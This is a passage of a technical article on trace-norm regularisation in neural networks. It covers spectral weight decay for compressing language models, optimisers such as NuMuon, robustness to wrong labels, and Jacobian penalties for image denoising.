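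The update differs from exact thresholding only for singular values smaller than ηλ. If ηλ is 0.01 and a singular value is 0.004, the subtraction gives −0.006, which is a singular value of 0.006 with its direction reversed. If we ignore the loss, the next step brings it back to 0.004, so the value stays tiny but never settles at zero. This did no harm in a language model with 124 million parameters, where exact thresholding at every step gave a similar effective rank but a higher final validation loss (the loss on text held out from training).

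### Compressing language models

Andriianov and colleagues trained LLaMA-architecture models with 124 to 500 million parameters on web text. They measured effective rank with the entropy formula that Arora and colleagues used for matrix factorisation. In the 257-million-parameter model, a penalty strength of 0.7 reduced the average effective rank 2.17-fold compared with no decay and raised validation loss by 1.10%. Stronger penalties lowered the rank and raised the loss further.

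An n by n matrix has n² entries, while two factors of rank r have 2nr, so factorising saves memory only if the rank is below half of n, and halves the storage when the rank is a quarter of n. To compress a trained model, Andriianov and colleagues cut each matrix to about its own effective rank using SVD-LLM, a method that takes into account which inputs a layer typically receives. Allowing a loss up to 4% above that of the best uncompressed model, they could compress a model with 500 million parameters 1.89 times after spectral weight decay and 1.14 times after ordinary weight decay. The compressed model ran 1.18 times as fast as the uncompressed one with spectral decay, and 1.01 times as fast with ordinary decay. The factorised models were faster only when processing large batches of text.

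Applying the penalty only after pretraining worked much less well. Andriianov and colleagues took a 124-million-parameter model trained with ordinary weight decay and briefly continued training it with spectral weight decay. The rank barely changed until they made the penalty far stronger than in pretraining, and the loss at any given rank was substantially higher than when the penalty was applied during pretraining. The method also worked poorly with Muon, an optimiser used to train several recent large language models, because a large reduction in rank came with a steep rise in loss.

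González-Martínez and Liu (2026), in *SLORR*, had already used an approximate polar factor to penalise the trace norm, but they added the penalty to the training loss. Because Adam rescales individual gradients, a penalty added this way no longer shrinks all the singular values by the same amount. They also tested a second penalty, the squared trace norm divided by the squared Frobenius norm. For singular values 3 and 1, it equals 16/10 = 1.6, and it falls to 1 for a matrix of rank 1. Scaling the matrix does not change it, so it concentrates the singular values without favouring small weights. A small step enlarges any singular value above the squared Frobenius norm divided by the trace norm and shrinks the rest. Here that threshold is 2.5, so the 3 grows and the 1 shrinks, whereas a trace norm penalty shrinks both.

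González-Martínez and Liu ran more than 150 experiments on ImageNet with four image networks. At least one of their two penalties usually came close to the best competing method, but the best method varied with the network and the training set-up. One competitor, LoRITa, replaces each weight matrix with a product of matrices and applies weight decay to the factors, which amounts to a trace norm penalty when there are two factors. It was relatively weak when training continued from an existing network and did better when training started from scratch.

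González-Martínez and Liu tested only the ratio penalty on language models of 135 and 560 million parameters. The penalised models were slightly worse at predicting text before compression, but better once compression had removed 10% of the parameters, and their lead grew with further compression. Training for four or eight times as long made all the models harder to compress, though the penalised ones kept their advantage. Like Andriianov and colleagues, González-Martínez and Liu found it hard to lower the rank of a language model after pretraining without damaging its general abilities.

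### Limiting the trace norm of each update

*NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) limits the trace norm of each training step and leaves the weights unconstrained. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M and moves the weights along the polar factor of M, so every singular direction gets a step of equal size. NuMuon chooses the step best aligned with M, subject to a limit ρ on its spectral norm and a limit τ on its trace norm. This gives a step of size ρ to the strongest direction of M, then to the next strongest, and so on until the total reaches τ. If the singular values of M are 5, 2 and 1, with ρ = 1 and τ = 2, Muon's step has singular values 1, 1 and 1, and NuMuon's has 1, 1 and 0. In the main experiments, the share of directions that received a step fell from 100% to 25% during training.

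The table shows test perplexity (lower is better) for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The last two columns give the perplexity after compressing the model by 40% with two methods.

| Optimiser | Uncompressed | After SVD-LLM | After Dobi-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 18.75 | 27.94 | 28.83 |
| Muon | 15.39 | 26.39 | 20.44 |
| NuMuon | 17.56 | 19.18 | 18.63 |

The model trained with NuMuon performed worse than the one trained with Muon before compression, but better after it. In a smaller model, Dolatabadi and colleagues tried six versions of the limit, and none matched Muon's uncompressed perplexity of 19.20. The strictest limit, which let only 5% of the directions move, gave a perplexity of 29.13 before compression and 31.93 after 80% compression, compared with 50.31 for the Muon model after the same compression.

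### Wrong labels

If a low trace norm limits what a network can memorise, the penalty should help most when many training labels are wrong. Andriianov and colleagues tested this on 3,000 MNIST images with a fully connected network and a recurrent network that read each image row by row, each with about 15 million weights. They replaced between 10% and 60% of the labels at random, trained for a fixed 60 passes through the data, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Even with 60% of the labels replaced, the right label is still by far the most common for each digit, so a network that does not fit the wrong labels can do well.

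| Network | Labels replaced | No decay | Ordinary weight decay | Spectral weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Fully connected | 60% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| Recurrent | 10% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Recurrent | 60% | 51.7% | 51.2% | 65.6% |

At 60% noise, ordinary weight decay made almost no difference, while spectral weight decay raised accuracy by 17.8 points in the fully connected network and 14.4 points in the recurrent one. At 10% noise, the fully connected network had the same average and spread as it did without decay, so the tuning probably set the penalty at or near zero.

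They also trained BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, on four text classification tasks. They penalised the trace norm of the change from the pretrained weights, so that the penalty would not erase what the model had learned in pretraining. The baseline was a squared Frobenius penalty on the same change, rather than ordinary weight decay. The trace norm penalty gave higher accuracy than the baseline on every task at every noise level, by up to 4.6 points, but most of the protection against label noise came from penalising the change with either norm. On the news dataset AG News, with 60% of the labels replaced, accuracy was 44.1% with no penalty, 78.4% with the Frobenius penalty and 81.1% with the trace norm penalty.

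The comparison leaves out early stopping, which can end training before the network memorises the wrong labels. Andriianov and colleagues excluded it because, they argue, practitioners often have no correctly labelled validation data for choosing when to stop. But they used such data, in separate runs, to choose the strength of each penalty. Someone who has that data could also use it to stop early, and the experiments do not show whether the penalty would still help.

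### Clean data

None of these experiments shows that a trace norm penalty on the weights lowers a network's error on new data when the training labels are correct. Andriianov and colleagues ran the classification tests only with label noise. In their language models, the loss on held-out text rose as the rank fell. NuMuon and the SLORR ratio penalty also made uncompressed language models worse. González-Martínez and Liu mention an earlier study in which a trace norm penalty improved generalisation, but that penalty applied to the values the layers compute, not the weights.

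Such a benefit would be hard to detect in language models. Andriianov and colleagues trained theirs on about 20 tokens per parameter from a very large collection of text, so the models had little opportunity to memorise their data and the penalty had little overfitting to prevent. A fairer test would use a small, correctly labelled data set and a network large enough to overfit it. On the present evidence, the penalty clearly makes networks easier to compress. It probably also helps them resist wrong labels, though the evidence for this comes from one group's fairly small experiments.

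### Penalising the Jacobian

In matrix completion, the trace norm penalty applies to the whole function the model computes, because the matrix W determines every prediction. A layer of a ReLU network is only one part of the network's function. The closest equivalent of W in a nonlinear network is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. In a linear network, the Jacobian equals W at every input, so penalising its average trace norm is the same as penalising the trace norm of W.

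The Jacobian also avoids two problems with weight matrices. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes the trace norms of its layers but leaves the function, and therefore the Jacobian, unchanged. For the network that computes |x| with two hidden units, the product of the weight matrices is zero, but the Jacobian is 1 or −1 and has a trace norm of 1. A low-rank Jacobian means that the output responds to only a few kinds of change in the input, which can differ from one input to another. This suits data such as images if small realistic changes, such as in lighting or expression, span only a few directions.

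The obstacle is the size of the Jacobian. For a network that maps a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to another such image, it would take up nearly 40 terabytes. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, found a way around this by extending the identity behind maximum-margin matrix factorisation. They split the network into two halves, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), and penalise

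½(‖J_g‖_F² + ‖J_h‖_F²)

where J_g and J_h are the Jacobians of the halves. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of f is the product J_g J_h, so this penalty is never smaller than the trace norm of J_f. They proved that, over all smooth functions g and h, with any number of values passing between them, minimising the loss plus this penalty reaches the same lowest value as using the trace norm itself. In the proof, they divide the inputs into small regions where f is almost linear, split f into balanced factors in each region, and then join and smooth the pieces. For a network of fixed size, only the inequality is certain.

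The method also avoids computing the two Jacobians. If we add random noise of standard deviation σ to the input of h, the average squared change in its output is about σ²‖J_h‖_F². The same estimate works for g, so computing the penalty takes two extra partial passes through the network for each example.

Scarvelis and Solomon tested the penalty on denoising images without clean training examples. A network trained only to reproduce its noisy input will copy the noise too. The linear case shows how the penalty prevents this. If the noisy data have variance v along some direction and the model multiplies that direction by a, training with penalty strength η minimises ½v(a − 1)² + ηa. The solution is a = 1 − η/v, or zero if v is below η. If η equals the noise variance, say 1, a direction containing only noise has v = 1 and is removed. A direction with signal variance 4 has v = 5 and gets a =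 0.8, the best possible factor for recovering the signal. A squared Frobenius penalty of the same strength would give a = v/(v + η) and keep half of the pure noise.

The table shows their results on ImageNet images with pixel values from −1 to 1 and added noise of standard deviation 1 or 2. The measure is peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

| Method | What it learns from | Noise 1 | Noise 2 |
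|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D, a classical method | No training | 21.26 | 18.71 |
| Jacobian trace norm penalty | One noisy copy of each image | 23.10 | 21.05 |
| Noise2Noise | Several noisy copies of each image | 23.12 | 21.21 |
| Supervised network | Noisy and clean pairs | 23.37 | 21.39 |

The penalised network came within 0.4 decibels of one trained with clean images. This is good evidence that a low Jacobian trace norm is a useful bias for images, although the method requires a known noise level. Scarvelis and Solomon also penalised the encoder of an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images of faces. Moving along the strongest directions of its Jacobian changed the facial expression, whereas in an unpenalised model it changed only the colours. They did not test classification.

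Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST and found no advantage for a trace norm penalty over a squared Frobenius penalty on the Jacobian of the whole network. The Frobenius penalty was better at making the network robust to small changes in the images and at aligning its Jacobian at each training image with that image.

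Their theory suggests why. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output at x is J(x)x, so any part of the Jacobian that acts on directions perpendicular to x adds to the Jacobian's norm without changing the output. If the loss on each training example can change independently of the others, the best classifier under a limit on the Frobenius norm has a Jacobian of rank 1 at every training example. The simpler Frobenius penalty already produces the low rank that the trace norm is meant to provide.

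A low-rank Jacobian can also be the wrong goal. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) considers a robot controller that turns the robot's state into movements of its joints and gripper. Each movement should be able to respond separately to a change in the state. This requires a full-rank Jacobian, but a trace norm penalty tends to remove the weaker responses.

Unlike a trace norm penalty on the matrix of a linear model, a trace norm penalty on a network's Jacobian also doesn't by itself limit how many arbitrary labels the network can memorise. Suppose the inputs lie in a unit square and the network has one output, so the trace norm of its Jacobian is the length of its gradient. If a function is 1 inside a small disc and falls steeply to 0 at the edge, its average gradient length over the square equals the disc's circumference. To fit arbitrary labels of 0 and 1 on 50,000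 points, we can draw a disc of radius 0.000001 around each point labelled 1. With 25,000 discs, the penalty is only about 0.16, even when we average it over the whole square, and shrinking the discs brings it as close to zero as we like. A network of ordinary size may be unable to represent such a function, but in that case its size or weights limit what it can memorise, not the penalty. A linear model can't avoid the penalty this way, because its Jacobian is the same matrix at every input.
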